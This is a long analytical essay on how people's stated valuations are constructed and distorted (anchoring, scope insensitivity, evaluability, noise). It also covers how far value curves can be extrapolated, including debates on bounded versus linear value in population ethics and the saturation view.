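In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments in which people seemed to form their preferences as they answered. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino compared a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two about equally often, but 88 per cent set a higher selling price on the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 per cent priced the second higher.

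The same conflict appears without gambles. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, yet 75 per cent put a higher cash price on the later one. Slovic attributes this largely to scale compatibility, which gives the payments extra weight when the answer is also in dollars. An analyst would therefore conclude that the extra $900 was worth the wait if they used the prices, but not if they used the choices.

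A person's answers can also be consistent with one another and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real purchase could follow. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

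The later experiments are more informative about the shape of a value curve because they varied an amount. People listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound, then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for various lengths of time. A random draw decided the actual price, so naming their true minimum was the best strategy. In the first of these experiments, before people named their prices, the researchers asked some of the 132 participants whether they would repeat the sound for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Those asked about 10 cents went on to demand 40 cents on average, and those asked about 50 cents demanded 60. The gap showed no sign of closing over nine rounds, even though everyone had by then heard exactly what they were pricing.

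The table shows the average demands by duration. The last column gives the share of the increase in demands between the shortest and longest sounds that had occurred by the middle duration. If demands rose in a straight line with duration, this share would be 0.40 in every row.

| Experiment | Shortest | Middle | Longest | Share of the rise by the middle duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 and 60 seconds, all participants | $0.28 | $0.49 | $0.66 | 0.54 |
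| 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in rising order | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 | 0.53 |
| 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in falling order | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 | 0.52 |
| Auction of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, after a 10-cent question | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 | 0.33 |
| Auction of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, after a $1 question | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 | 0.52 |

Ariely and colleagues call the relationship between payment and duration almost linear, but in the first row the payment rises by about 1 cent a second up to 30 seconds and by 0.6 cents a second after that. More importantly, this bend depended little on the opening question. In the first experiment, the ratios between the payments for different durations were about the same in every group, so the opening question had multiplied the whole curve by a single factor. Rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1 removes that factor, so the opening question distorts the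 weight rather than the rescaled curve.

Asking about the long sounds in rising order instead of falling order added between $1.77 and $1.99 to every payment. The increments hardly changed, which is why the second and third rows end in nearly the same number. But if an analyst assumes that zero seconds of sound requires zero payment and fits a power curve through the shortest and longest durations, the payment for each further second falls with an η of 0.64 in the rising order and 0.47 in the falling order. This is a good reason to work from increments within a range instead of total valuations.

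The auction is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Its average bids curve one way after the low question and the other way after the high one. Only 53 students took part, bidding in eight small groups, so the difference in shape may be due to chance.

Much of the difficulty may come from having to answer in money. After pricing the long sounds, students ranked five minutes of the noise among ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. Their social security numbers had changed their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking. A ranking of eleven events is coarse, but it suggests that people can place a strange experience among familiar ones even when they can't put a price on it. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report cases in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or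 bad, even after sampling it.

### Whether the amounts shown bend the curve

Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, tried to change the shape of the utility curve. They gave students 150 choices between gambles, such as a 60 per cent chance of £200 or a certain £10. The prizes were £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500 for one group, and £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500 for the other. The fitted curve was concave in the first group and convex in the second. The first group appeared to put a higher utility on £200 than the second did on £310.

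The researchers had predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling, which holds that people judge an amount by counting how many of the other amounts they have in mind are smaller. In a second experiment, £200 was larger than four of the other five prizes for one group, but larger than only two of the other five for a second group. As the theory predicts, £200 seemed more valuable to the first group. If the theory is right, a curve with diminishing returns may show only that the person has met many small amounts and few large ones. An analyst could then produce a curve of almost any shape by choosing the questions.

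Stewart and researchers from other laboratories later tested the effect again in *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019), which combined 14 new experiments with the five original ones, with 1,880 participants in total. Seven of the eight close copies reproduced the result. The team then gave each person a mixture of choices from both sets of prizes, without indicating which set each choice came from. Because each person now had a single mixed collection of amounts in mind, decision by sampling predicts a single curve. But when the researchers sorted the choices back into the two sets and fitted each separately, the two curves still differed.

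Alempaki and colleagues did not find the effect when they compared the choices directly, without fitting a model. Their simulations suggest that it can arise when the model used to fit the choices is slightly wrong. For example, suppose a person values every extra pound equally but chooses almost at random when little is at stake, so that the odds of taking the safer gamble are e^(d/50), where d is its advantage in expected pounds. A 40 per cent chance of £10 is worth £6 less than a 20 per cent chance of £50, but this person still takes the safer gamble 47 per cent of the time. Fitting a model that sets the odds equal to the ratio of expected utilities would give £50 only 2.3 times the value of £10, although this person values it five times as much. This false sign of diminishing value comes from the assumption about errors, and its size depends on which amounts the questions contain.

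*A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* describes a more direct check, which the researchers planned publicly in advance. The 728 people included in the analysis made 60 choices involving mostly low or mostly high payments, then six choices that were the same for everyone. Those who had seen mostly low payments took the riskier option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who had seen mostly high payments. The evidence favoured no effect by about twelve to one.

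Changing the description of the options did affect people's choices. Half of the participants read about gambles, and the other half read about jobs on the website where they had signed up for the study, with the same payments and the same chances of being paid. People who had done fewer than 50 such jobs chose the riskier option about 29 per cent of the time when it was described as a gamble and about 62 per cent of the time when it was described as a job. Among people who had done more than 5,000, the difference was small. The researchers didn't assign experience, so other differences between the groups may be responsible, but the pattern fits the idea that familiarity makes people's answers more stable.

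These results remove the best evidence that seeing many small amounts creates diminishing returns. The preregistered test kept the lowest and highest payments the same, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the range. In an auction that Stewart and colleagues cite, doubling the range of possible prices doubled what people would pay to avoid a series of electric shocks.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

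Researchers call it scope insensitivity when people value very different amounts of something nearly the same. The best-known example is from the early 1990s, when William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in two American malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only $10 more to save 200,000 birds than to save 20,000.

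Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found something similar in 1992 when they asked Canadians what they would pay for goods that were parts of one another. One group valued a broad package of environmental services, a second valued only the disaster preparedness in that package, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and trained staff within disaster preparedness. The median answers were $50, $50 and $25. People who first valued the whole package and then divided up the total assigned far less to the equipment and staff than people asked only about those. They argued that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a cause, and that contributing to a small cause provides nearly as much of it as contributing to a large one.

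On this account, the diminishing returns are in the satisfaction of giving. Using the curve to decide how many birds to save would confuse that satisfaction with the value of saving them.

The unit may also explain part of the result for the birds. The questionnaire told people that the deaths came to much less than 1 per cent of the bird population, less than 1 per cent, or about 2 per cent. Anyone who thought in percentages saw three amounts close to nothing. We would learn little from their answers about how they value individual birds, just as we learn little about a garden's area from a curve for its side until we convert the units.

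Kimberly Rollins and Audrey Lyke replied in 1998 that the value of knowing that something exists may fall quickly as the amount of it grows. They studied proposals for new wilderness parks in northern Canada and argued that people can care a great deal about the first few and very little about later ones. A survey that compares two large amounts would then find no difference, even among people who read every number. This is a sound objection to treating every such result as an error, but it needs evidence from smaller amounts, where each addition should still matter. For the birds, nobody asked about amounts below 2,000, so that evidence is missing.

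Other defenders of the surveys point out that the famous failures are unrepresentative. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson found that most studies that tested for scope had detected a significant difference between the values people gave for different amounts. With enough respondents, however, even the difference between $25 for one lake and $28 for two hundred would be statistically significant. Arrow, Solow and colleagues advised the American government on using such surveys to assess damage from oil spills. Their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) counts inadequate responsiveness to scope as a sign that a survey is unreliable. But judging whether a response is adequate requires knowing how much the value ought to rise, which is what the survey was supposed to measure.

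### Amounts that are hard to judge alone

A person may read a number carefully and still not know whether it is large. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people rated two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who each saw only one candidate rated the first more highly. People who saw both preferred the second, because they could compare 5,000 jobs with 1,000.

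Psychologists call this property evaluability. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang argue that sensitivity to an amount depends on whether people see it alone or next to others, how much they know about the typical range, and whether humans can sense the quantity without learning, as they can with warmth. Someone who has shopped for flats knows whether 60 square metres is large. Most people have no such standard for hectares of protected seabed, so their answers about areas seen alone will barely vary with size, whatever they care about.

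Showing the amounts together can also exaggerate the difference between them. Hsee and Zhang found that people who compare two options predict a larger difference in happiness than people report when each has only one of them. For example, a buyer who sees two televisions in a shop notices a difference in picture quality that they won't notice at home with only one. If a person will live with only one amount, the steeper curve from joint comparison may overstate what the increase is worth to them.

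Cognitive noise offers a more general explanation. A person who is unsure how to turn an amount into an answer may stay close to a default. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber, Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang ran more than 30 experiments, on topics from saving to environmental policy, and asked people how certain they were that their decisions were right for them. In 93 per cent of the experiments, the less certain people were, the less their decisions changed with the amounts in the problem. Where a problem had a correct answer, people's responses always changed too little with the amounts.

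Noise of this kind need not bend a value curve. Suppose the answer is

λ v(x) + (1 − λ) d

where d is the default and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is the same for every amount, all the increments shrink in proportion, and rescaling the curve from 0 to 1 restores its true shape. A false bend appears when people become less certain as the amounts become stranger.

| Amount | True value | λ | Answer, with a default of 10 |
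|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 18 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.6 | 28 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.4 | 38 |

In this invented example, the person values every unit equally, but the three doublings add 8, 10 and 10 points to the answer, so an analyst would see a nearly logarithmic curve. Enke and colleagues suggest that many well-known findings of diminishing sensitivity arise in this way. Their evidence is strongest where someone can calculate the right answer, which nobody can do for the value of friendship or birds. It shows that uncertainty often flattens curves, but not how much of the flattening in any particular curve comes from uncertainty.

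### Whether practice reveals a settled preference

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people have consistent preferences and discover them with practice. On this "discovered preference" view, people first answer an unfamiliar question impulsively. With repetition, feedback and a reason to care, they learn what they want, and the odd effects of wording fade. Plott had found contrary evidence himself. In 1979, he and David Grether tried to show that psychologists' findings of conflicts between people's choices and the prices they state did not apply to economics, but the conflicts persisted in their experiments.

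Later work gave him some support. Slovic reports that two research teams finally eliminated those conflicts between prices and choices in experimental markets, using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But a person can learn to give consistent answers without discovering anything. A trader who loses money whenever a price contradicts a choice has good reason to make the two agree, and can do so by changing either one.

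In the auction of unpleasant sounds, the bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, as Plott would expect. But the groups that had begun with the 10-cent question and those that had begun with the $1 question did not move towards each other. Participants learned from the bids on the board, but everyone in the room had heard the same arbitrary number. Agreement within a group or within one person is therefore weak evidence of a discovered preference. A more convincing test is whether people who start from different points arrive at the same curve.

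Nine rounds in 25 minutes may be too few, but another experiment by Ariely and colleagues suggests that first impressions last. In it, 44 students priced three different sounds after questions that mentioned 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. By the last sound, everyone had been given all three figures. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63, even though the most recent figure was 90 cents for the first group and 10 cents for the second.

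Plott's view is most plausible for goods that people use often and whose effects they can feel, such as free time or other people's company. It is less plausible for goods such as lakes, because people rarely get feedback on whether they have paid for too few.

### Deciding what still counts

Suppose an analyst asks how much better 2,000 friends would be than 20. Someone who saw one friend a day would take about five and a half years to see all 2,000. Before judging how valuable this would be, the person answering has to decide whether people seen so rarely are friends.

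Two people could agree about every friendship they have ever encountered and still disagree about how many of the 2,000 relationships count. One thinks friendship matters because friends know each other well, and so counts perhaps 50. The other thinks it matters because friends wish each other well, and counts them all. Both have the same facts about the relationships, but they care about friendship for different reasons, and they had never had to choose between those reasons in ordinary life.

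Researchers who hoped to teach machines human concepts while avoiding human values have run into this difficulty. They planned to collect many factual questions with known answers, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and let people decide what to do. The objection is that people revise their concepts when a situation is strange enough, and that their values guide the revision. If so, even an accurate record of how someone uses a word today doesn't determine how they would use it in such a situation.

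Those who make this argument treat it as unproven, and it is stronger for some concepts than for others. When chemists found out what water was made of, their discovery largely settled which liquids counted as water. No similar discovery seems likely to settle whether a person is free if they can do anything they like but always follow a trusted adviser. Someone who values freedom for the results of good choices may say yes, while someone who values making up their own mind may say no.

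A third possible meaning of a flat answer is that the person registered all 2,000 people and wants as many friends as possible, but decided that the later ones aren't friends. The extra people would then add less and less friendship, even though the returns to friendship itself would not be diminishing.

The best remedy is to separate the two judgements. An analyst can describe the new situation in detail without using the word "friendship", ask which of the relationships count as friendships and why, and only then ask about value. If the person counts 50 of them, the analyst should plot the value at 50 friendships. If the person can't say what counts, the analyst should ask about the situation as a whole and leave the answer off the friendship curve. If the person changes their mind about what counts after thinking of another example, the change is worth recording because it can move the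 curve more than any error in a midvalue.

### A procedure for testing the answers

Once it is clear what the amounts refer to, the simplest test is to ask separate samples about different amounts. Each person sees only one amount, so nobody can produce a sensible-looking curve just by giving larger answers for larger amounts. The samples have to be large. If offers have a standard deviation of $100 and each group has 400 people, a difference between groups must be about $14 to be statistically significant, which is more than the whole rise in the lake example. Another group should see all the amounts together. If its curve is much steeper, the separate answers were probably flat because people couldn't judge one amount on its own. If both curves are flat, satiation becomes more likely, but people who are buying moral satisfaction would also produce two flat curves.

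A single person can't be divided into separate samples that are each asked about a different amount. The closest substitute is to ask that person about one amount per session, with sessions some weeks apart and the amounts not in steadily increasing order. Remembering earlier answers will still make the person's answers look more consistent than they are. Opening with a question that doesn't suggest a figure avoids the starting-point bias that affected midvalue splitting.

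An adding-up test is more demanding. The price of a whole improvement should equal the price of its first part plus the price of the rest for someone who already has, and has paid for, the first part:

W(0 → 10) = W(0 → 1) + W(1 → 10)

In the lake example, one group offered $27 to protect ten lakes and another offered $25 to protect one. A third group reads that one lake is already safe, that they have paid $25 towards it, and that nine more need protection. If returns really diminish that fast, the third group should offer about $2. If it offers $24 instead, the parts total $49 while the whole is worth only $27. Diminishing returns can't explain that gap, because the third group valued the nine lakes knowing that the first was already safe. The question has to mention the $25 payment because people with less money left may offer less.

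In 2015, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this test to a survey on river and lake quality, which had already passed an ordinary scope test. The prices given for the parts added up to about three times the price given for the whole. A failure like this shows that the answers don't lie on any one value curve, but not whether the price of the whole is too low or the prices of the parts are too high. Answers can also pass the test without reflecting the value of the lakes, because someone who has already paid for the satisfaction of helping may offer only $2 for the other nine lakes without considering the lakes themselves.

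Varying the range shows whether a person's answer depends on the amounts or on their position in the range. On a square-root curve, the midvalue point is about 30 when the range runs from 1 to 100 and about 56 when it runs from 25 to 100. A person who always picks a point three tenths of the way up will say about 30 and then about 47. The bottom of the range has to change because, if both ranges start from zero, any given power curve puts the midvalue at the same fraction of both, and someone who follows that curve can't be distinguished from someone who copies the position. Varying the range can't reveal a person who ignores large numbers in the same way every time.

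Confidence ratings can help distinguish cognitive noise from real satiation. After each answer, the person rates how likely their true valuation is to be within, say, 10 per cent of it. If curves are straighter among people who are more certain, uncertainty probably accounts for some of the flattening. If the most certain people's curves are as flat as everyone else's, real satiation is more likely. However, the groups may differ in other ways, since someone who knows lakes well may be both more certain and fonder of them. Confidence can also be misplaced, as when a person who gives $25 to every good cause is quite sure of the figure but hasn't considered how much of the good is being offered.

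Repeating the questions after people have experienced the good is the only one of these tests that gives them new information about it. Suppose half of a group is first asked a question that mentions a small amount of free time, and the other half is asked one that mentions a large amount. Everyone then gets one extra free evening a week for a month, and later gets three. If the two halves end up with the same curve, the first answers were mistakes that experience corrected. If each half becomes more consistent but the gap between them remains, people have only learned to give consistent answers. If both curves change together, the test can't distinguish people who have discovered an old preference from people who have acquired a new one. The test also covers only amounts that someone can arrange for people to try, so the analyst should record the largest amount each person has lived with.

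## Extending a curve beyond the amounts people have experienced

Some decisions involve more of a good than anyone has experienced. Whoever uses the curve then has to decide how it continues, because even good answers within the tested range don't determine its shape beyond that range.

In the parkland example, a power curve and a saturating exponential both fitted the person's answers at 0, 2.5 and 8 hectares per thousand residents. Suppose a planner wants to know the value of 80 hectares, or 800 square metres per resident. On the power curve, 80 hectares are worth 10^0.596, or about 3.9, times as much as 8. On the exponential, they are worth only about 1.2 times as much, because that curve has already reached 81 per cent of its ceiling at 8 hectares. The difference comes entirely from the choice of formula, since both curves were fitted to the same answers.

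### Five curves through the same answers

Other formulas give different figures. The table adds a logarithm that starts from zero, a second curve with a ceiling, and a quadratic like the one for free time. Each curve passes through the same three points, and 8 hectares are worth 1 on every curve.

| Curve, before rescaling | Amount worth 0.25 | Amount worth 0.75 | Value of 16 ha | Value of 80 ha |
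|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, x^0.60 | 0.8 ha | 4.9 ha | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + x/2.1) | 1.0 ha | 4.7 ha | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| x/(x + 6.7) | 1.1 ha | 4.6 ha | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Saturating exponential, r = 4.8 | 1.1 ha | 4.5 ha | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Quadratic, peak at 8.6 ha | 1.1 ha | 4.3 ha | 0.3 | −69 |

Hardly anyone judging amounts below 8 hectares could tell x/(x + 6.7) from the exponential, yet the first curve has a ceiling of 1.8 and the second has a ceiling of 1.2. The quadratic is equally reasonable within that range but gives absurd values beyond it.

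More careful questioning wouldn't remove the problem. Raising the midvalue from 2.2 to 2.8 hectares, a change about the size of the anchoring effect, moves the power curve's figure for 80 hectares from 3.4 to 4.6 and the exponential's from 1.1 to 1.4. The two ranges are still far apart. Even perfect answers would fit a curve that follows the power curve up to 8 hectares and is flat beyond that.

An analyst can set limits on the value of a larger amount without choosing a formula. Suppose more parkland is never worse and returns keep diminishing. Between 2.5 and 8 hectares the curve rises from 0.5 to 1, or 0.091 per hectare, and it can't rise faster than that beyond 8 hectares. The value of 80 hectares is therefore between 1 and 7.5.

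### What could justify a choice of formula

The best reason for a formula is a mechanism that produces it. Suppose a friendship that gets t hours a week is worth t/(t + 1), so that one hour gives half of the most it could be worth. A person who divides 20 hours a week equally among n friends gets a total of

n × (20/n) / (20/n + 1) = 20n / (n + 20)

This has the same form as x/(x + 6.7), but here it follows from a limit on time. Twenty friends are worth 10 and 2,000 are worth 19.8, so having 2,000 is about twice as good. If a friendship were worth √t instead, the total would be √(20n), and 2,000 friends would be ten times as good as 20. With 2,000 friends, each gets 36 seconds a week. The two versions differ mainly in the value they give to 36 seconds with a friend, which is much easier to judge than the value of 2,000 friendships.

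The case for a ceiling on value is strongest for goods that meet bodily needs, because people can eat only so much in a day. This reasoning applies only partly to parkland, since limited time caps the value of walking in parks but not the value of wildlife or of knowing that the parks exist. A city of a million people would also need 800 square kilometres of park to reach the extrapolated amount. That would lengthen journeys and change housing, so a curve that varies only parkland may not describe any city that could be built.

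People who already have unusually large amounts can also provide support for extending the curve. The power curve and the exponential differ by 0.32 at 16 hectares, but by at most about 0.07 inside the tested range, so one good answer from just beyond that range is more useful than many from the middle. But residents of very green towns may have moved there because they love parks, and their curve would then be too steep for everyone else.

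Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use reports of extreme experiences in a similar way. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, about 60 million times as long as five seconds. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both writers exaggerated, but think that minds unlike ours might be capable of much better experiences. These reports are evidence against a ceiling on value just above ordinary happiness, but they don't show how value grows with the quantity of a good. "Twice as intense" also assumes that intensity has a true zero, and a value curve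 doesn't have one.

The remaining option is moral judgement, in which a person looks at what each formula implies about enormous amounts and keeps the one whose implications they accept after reflection. The weakness is that feelings also level off as amounts grow. Nobody can feel a thousand times more horror at a billion years of pain than at a million, so anyone who judges by feeling will conclude that value has a ceiling whether or not it does. The judgement deserves more weight if the person can explain why the later units add less.

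### Whether value has a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how the value of the whole future grows with the resources a civilisation uses. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit, while on a bounded view value can never exceed a fixed amount. They define value through gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the other future for certain. Their curves therefore show utility under risk, so a ceiling could reflect caution about gambles as well as diminishing value.

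A linear view is attractive because good things in one place keep their value whatever exists elsewhere, but its implications for gambles are much harder to accept. Suppose one option guarantees a wonderful society of a hundred billion people in our solar system, and the other offers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible, so on a linear view the gamble is more than 200,000 times as valuable as the guarantee. A linear view of total well-being also implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives.

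Judgements about small harms also suggest a ceiling. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks audiences to compare two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, and the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the extra bites, however long the lives last. If they are right, no number of bites is as bad as the torture.

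About as many people tell Temkin that a pain is preferable to a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Repeating that judgement step by step from the torture to the mosquito bites implies that the torture is better. If there were a limit to how bad each kind of pain could be, however long it lasted, the judgement would have to fail at some step, because tripling an already very long pain would make it almost no worse. One could also avoid the conclusion by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Temkin once favoured this and now leaves open which belief to give up.

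The example needs care because its durations are so long. If the pain lasts twice as long at each of forty steps, the final pain lasts more than two trillion years. Temkin notes that the same conflict arises when many people suffer at once, which removes the absurd durations but leaves the enormous quantities.

In a 2012 book he sketched a capped model of ideals, which limits how much any one ideal, such as well-being, equality or freedom, can add to the goodness of an outcome. It works like a gymnastics score with a maximum for each element. With a hard cap, more of a good eventually adds nothing, which many people find implausible. A curve that approaches the cap without reaching it avoids this objection, but other problems remain.

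Suppose well-being contributes 100W/(W + 1) points, where W is its total in billions of units. A trillion people with one unit each produce 99.90 points. If the average rises to five units, unequally but with nobody made worse off, the contribution rises to 99.98 points. The equal world is still better if equality is worth more than 0.08 points, even though nobody is better off in it and most people are much worse off. If low and high levels of well-being have separate caps, a population spread over many levels can score higher than the same population with everyone raised to the top level. Critics add that under any cap, the value of having a child today depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how well their lives went.

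A bounded view also has to specify what the ceiling applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that any smooth concave curve is almost straight over a small interval, as the logarithm was between 50 and 100 units. Humanity can probably change the universe's total only slightly, so a ceiling on that total would hardly affect choices here. A ceiling on the difference humanity makes would matter more, but views with that kind of ceiling conflict with standard principles for ranking uncertain prospects.

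The value of an outcome also depends on whether the curve applies to goods and bads separately or to the balance between them. Take the curve x/(x + 1), and compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and none of bad. If the curve applies separately, the values are 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and 5/6 = 0.83, so the second outcome is better. If it applies to the balance, the values are 9/10 = 0.90 and 5/6 = 0.83, so the first is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate curves more natural, but under them a tiny proportion of bad things can remove most of the achievable value once goods are near their ceiling. More strangely, if a single curve applies to the balance and a million galaxies of good exactly offset a million of bad, adding one happy solar system could move the future from worthless to more than half as good as possible.

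Both sides face serious objections, and I don't think the ones against ceilings are weaker. Some of the dispute may matter less than it appears to. A reader of Forethought, a research organisation's newsletter, asked why value should have a ceiling when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. The reader noted that a logarithm still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but only with a vastly larger population. For practical amounts, however, a logarithm can behave much like a curve with a ceiling. Reaching ten times the value of 8 hectares would take about 147 square kilometres of park per person on the parkland logarithm, but 0.4 hectares per person on the power curve. Neither curve has a ceiling, and the difference between them matters far more to a planner than whether a ceiling exists.

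### Copies that add less

Some philosophers think that increasing the amount of a good adds less value when the additions are identical to what already exists. *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten who are all different. The second group seems more valuable. Similarly, a hundred identical copies of our universe don't seem much better than one.

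Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) turns this intuition into a formula. Every experience belongs to a type and adds to the total for that type and for similar ones. The value of each type's total follows a concave curve with a ceiling. In a simplified version with nine types and the curve x/(x + 1), a world that endlessly repeats one excellent experience always has a value below 6, because that experience adds to the totals of at most six types, while a varied world can approach 9. The case for this structure rests partly on moral judgements, including that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

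In follow-up replies to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill explains that, on this view, a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first, and the drop becomes large only when there are very many near-duplicates. This makes the ceiling almost impossible to detect by asking about familiar amounts. On the curve x/(x + 1,000), ten copies have 99 per cent of the value they would have if each added as much as the first, a thousand have half, and a million have a tenth of one per cent. Even perfect answers about up to ten copies would show almost no diminishing returns.

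The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing uniform excellent lives with varied ones makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill accepts this implication and compares it with a single life, in which a person might choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one. Another reader objects that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type may already be at its ceiling, so nothing anyone does here could add value.

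### One person's satiation and the value of more people

A person's own satiation is different from the diminishing moral value of more people enjoying a good. The same land could give one city 80 hectares of park per thousand residents or give ten cities of the same size 8 hectares each. On the exponential, the single city gets 1.2 times the value of 8 hectares. The ten cities together get 10 times that value if everyone counts equally. The general form is

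total value = F(N × v(x))

where N is the number of people, x is the amount each has, v is the personal value curve and F is the moral value of the combined benefits. A person who has had enough parkland has a flat v, which doesn't imply anything about F. The linear view keeps F straight, even if every v has a ceiling.

MacAskill's comparison with a single life would connect v and F. He argues that if variety matters within a life, and the boundaries between people aren't morally fundamental, it should matter across lives as well. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who has heard a song a thousand times may get little from hearing it again, but a new listener hears it for the first time. MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on boredom, which he sets aside in his example, but most evidence about satiation involves boredom, fatigue or lack of time, so it belongs in v.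 An analyst who needs F has to ask about it directly, for example with the question of whether it would be ten times as good for ten times as many people to have these parks.

### Trusting a curve only within its tested range

Researchers who discuss how machines might learn human values disagree about how far human judgements can be extrapolated. Some argue that people can judge situations within their reach, but that these judgements reveal little about very different ones. On this view, unless values are much simpler than they seem, simple extrapolation becomes less reliable as situations become less familiar. Others argue that people can only care about what they can comprehend, so the limits of human thought should keep values fairly simple. Sceptics reply that philosophers have looked for a simple account of human values for millennia without agreeing on one.

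The parkland curves fit the sceptical view. The gap between the power curve and the exponential grows from 0.3 at 16 hectares to 1.4 at 40 and 2.7 at 80. Using the curves to choose the best amount makes this problem worse, because it can lead to amounts with the least evidence. If each hectare costs 3 per cent of the value of the first eight, the best amount is about 10 hectares on the exponential and 76 on the power curve.

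One proposal is to treat the study of values like any applied science and trust a model only within the range that evidence supports. The city would then use the curve to justify no more than 8 hectares of parkland. If it wanted more, it could expand to 10 or 12 hectares, let people experience the change, and question them again.

Following the rule and stopping at 8 hectares gives a net value of 0.76 if the power curve is correct, when 76 hectares would have given 1.54. But if the exponential is correct, building 76 hectares gives −1.05. The rule is most attractive when a city can expand in steps and hard to apply when the only choice is between nothing and a very large amount. It also needs to cover combinations, because people may have judged 8 hectares of parkland and very dense housing separately but never together. Leaving the curve blank above 8 hectares is different from drawing it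 flat, which would also be an extrapolation.

### What to report about a curve

To report a curve honestly, researchers should first state what range of amounts the person judged, which part of that range the person has experienced, and how precise the person's answers were. They should also specify whether "more" means more for the same people or the same amount for more people.

The report then lists every formula that fits within that precision. Suppose the person gave quarter and three-quarter points of 1 and 4.5 hectares, to the nearest half hectare. Those answers rule out the power curve, but the other four curves in the table still fit. The report can drop the quadratic if the person says extra parkland would do no harm. The remaining three curves put the value of 80 hectares between 1.2 and 2.3. Because other formulas would fit too, the report should also give the wider limits that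 follow from diminishing returns alone, now 1 and about 6.5.

An analyst who prefers one formula should report the mechanism, evidence or moral judgement behind that preference, and the nearest amount at which a new answer could show the formula to be wrong. For parkland, that amount could be 16 hectares. If the second 8 hectares are worth about a fifth as much as the first 8, the exponential fits, and if they are worth more than a third as much, the logarithm fits better.

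## Making decisions while the curve is uncertain

Even with a list of curves that fit a person's answers, someone still has to choose how much parkland to build or how to spend a month. How much care the choice deserves depends on how much would be lost by acting on the wrong curve, which is often very little.

### What a wrong curve costs

The earlier example divided 100 units between friendship and leisure, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. If both curves are logarithmic, the best split is 60 to 40. A person who thinks they are square-root curves chooses 69 to 31 instead, which lowers total value by 0.019. Having only 98.1 units but splitting them correctly would lower it by the same amount, so the mistake wastes about 2 per cent of the budget.

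The table gives the waste for each combination of true and assumed curves.

| Curve the person acts on | Truth: x | Truth: √x | Truth: ln x | Truth: 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 31% | everything | everything |
| √x | 10% | 0 | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| ln x | 13% | 0.9% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 − 1/x | 15% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0 |

A person who assumes that value rises in a straight line with quantity allocates nothing to leisure. If value is actually logarithmic, total value falls without limit as leisure approaches zero, so even having just one unit to split between the two goods would have been better. Mistaking one curve with diminishing returns for another loses much less value, because total value changes little near its peak.

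Treating a square root as a straight line wastes 31 per cent of the budget, while the reverse mistake wastes 10 per cent. Someone who can't rule out any of the four curves would do well to assume a square root, which never wastes more than about 10 per cent here.

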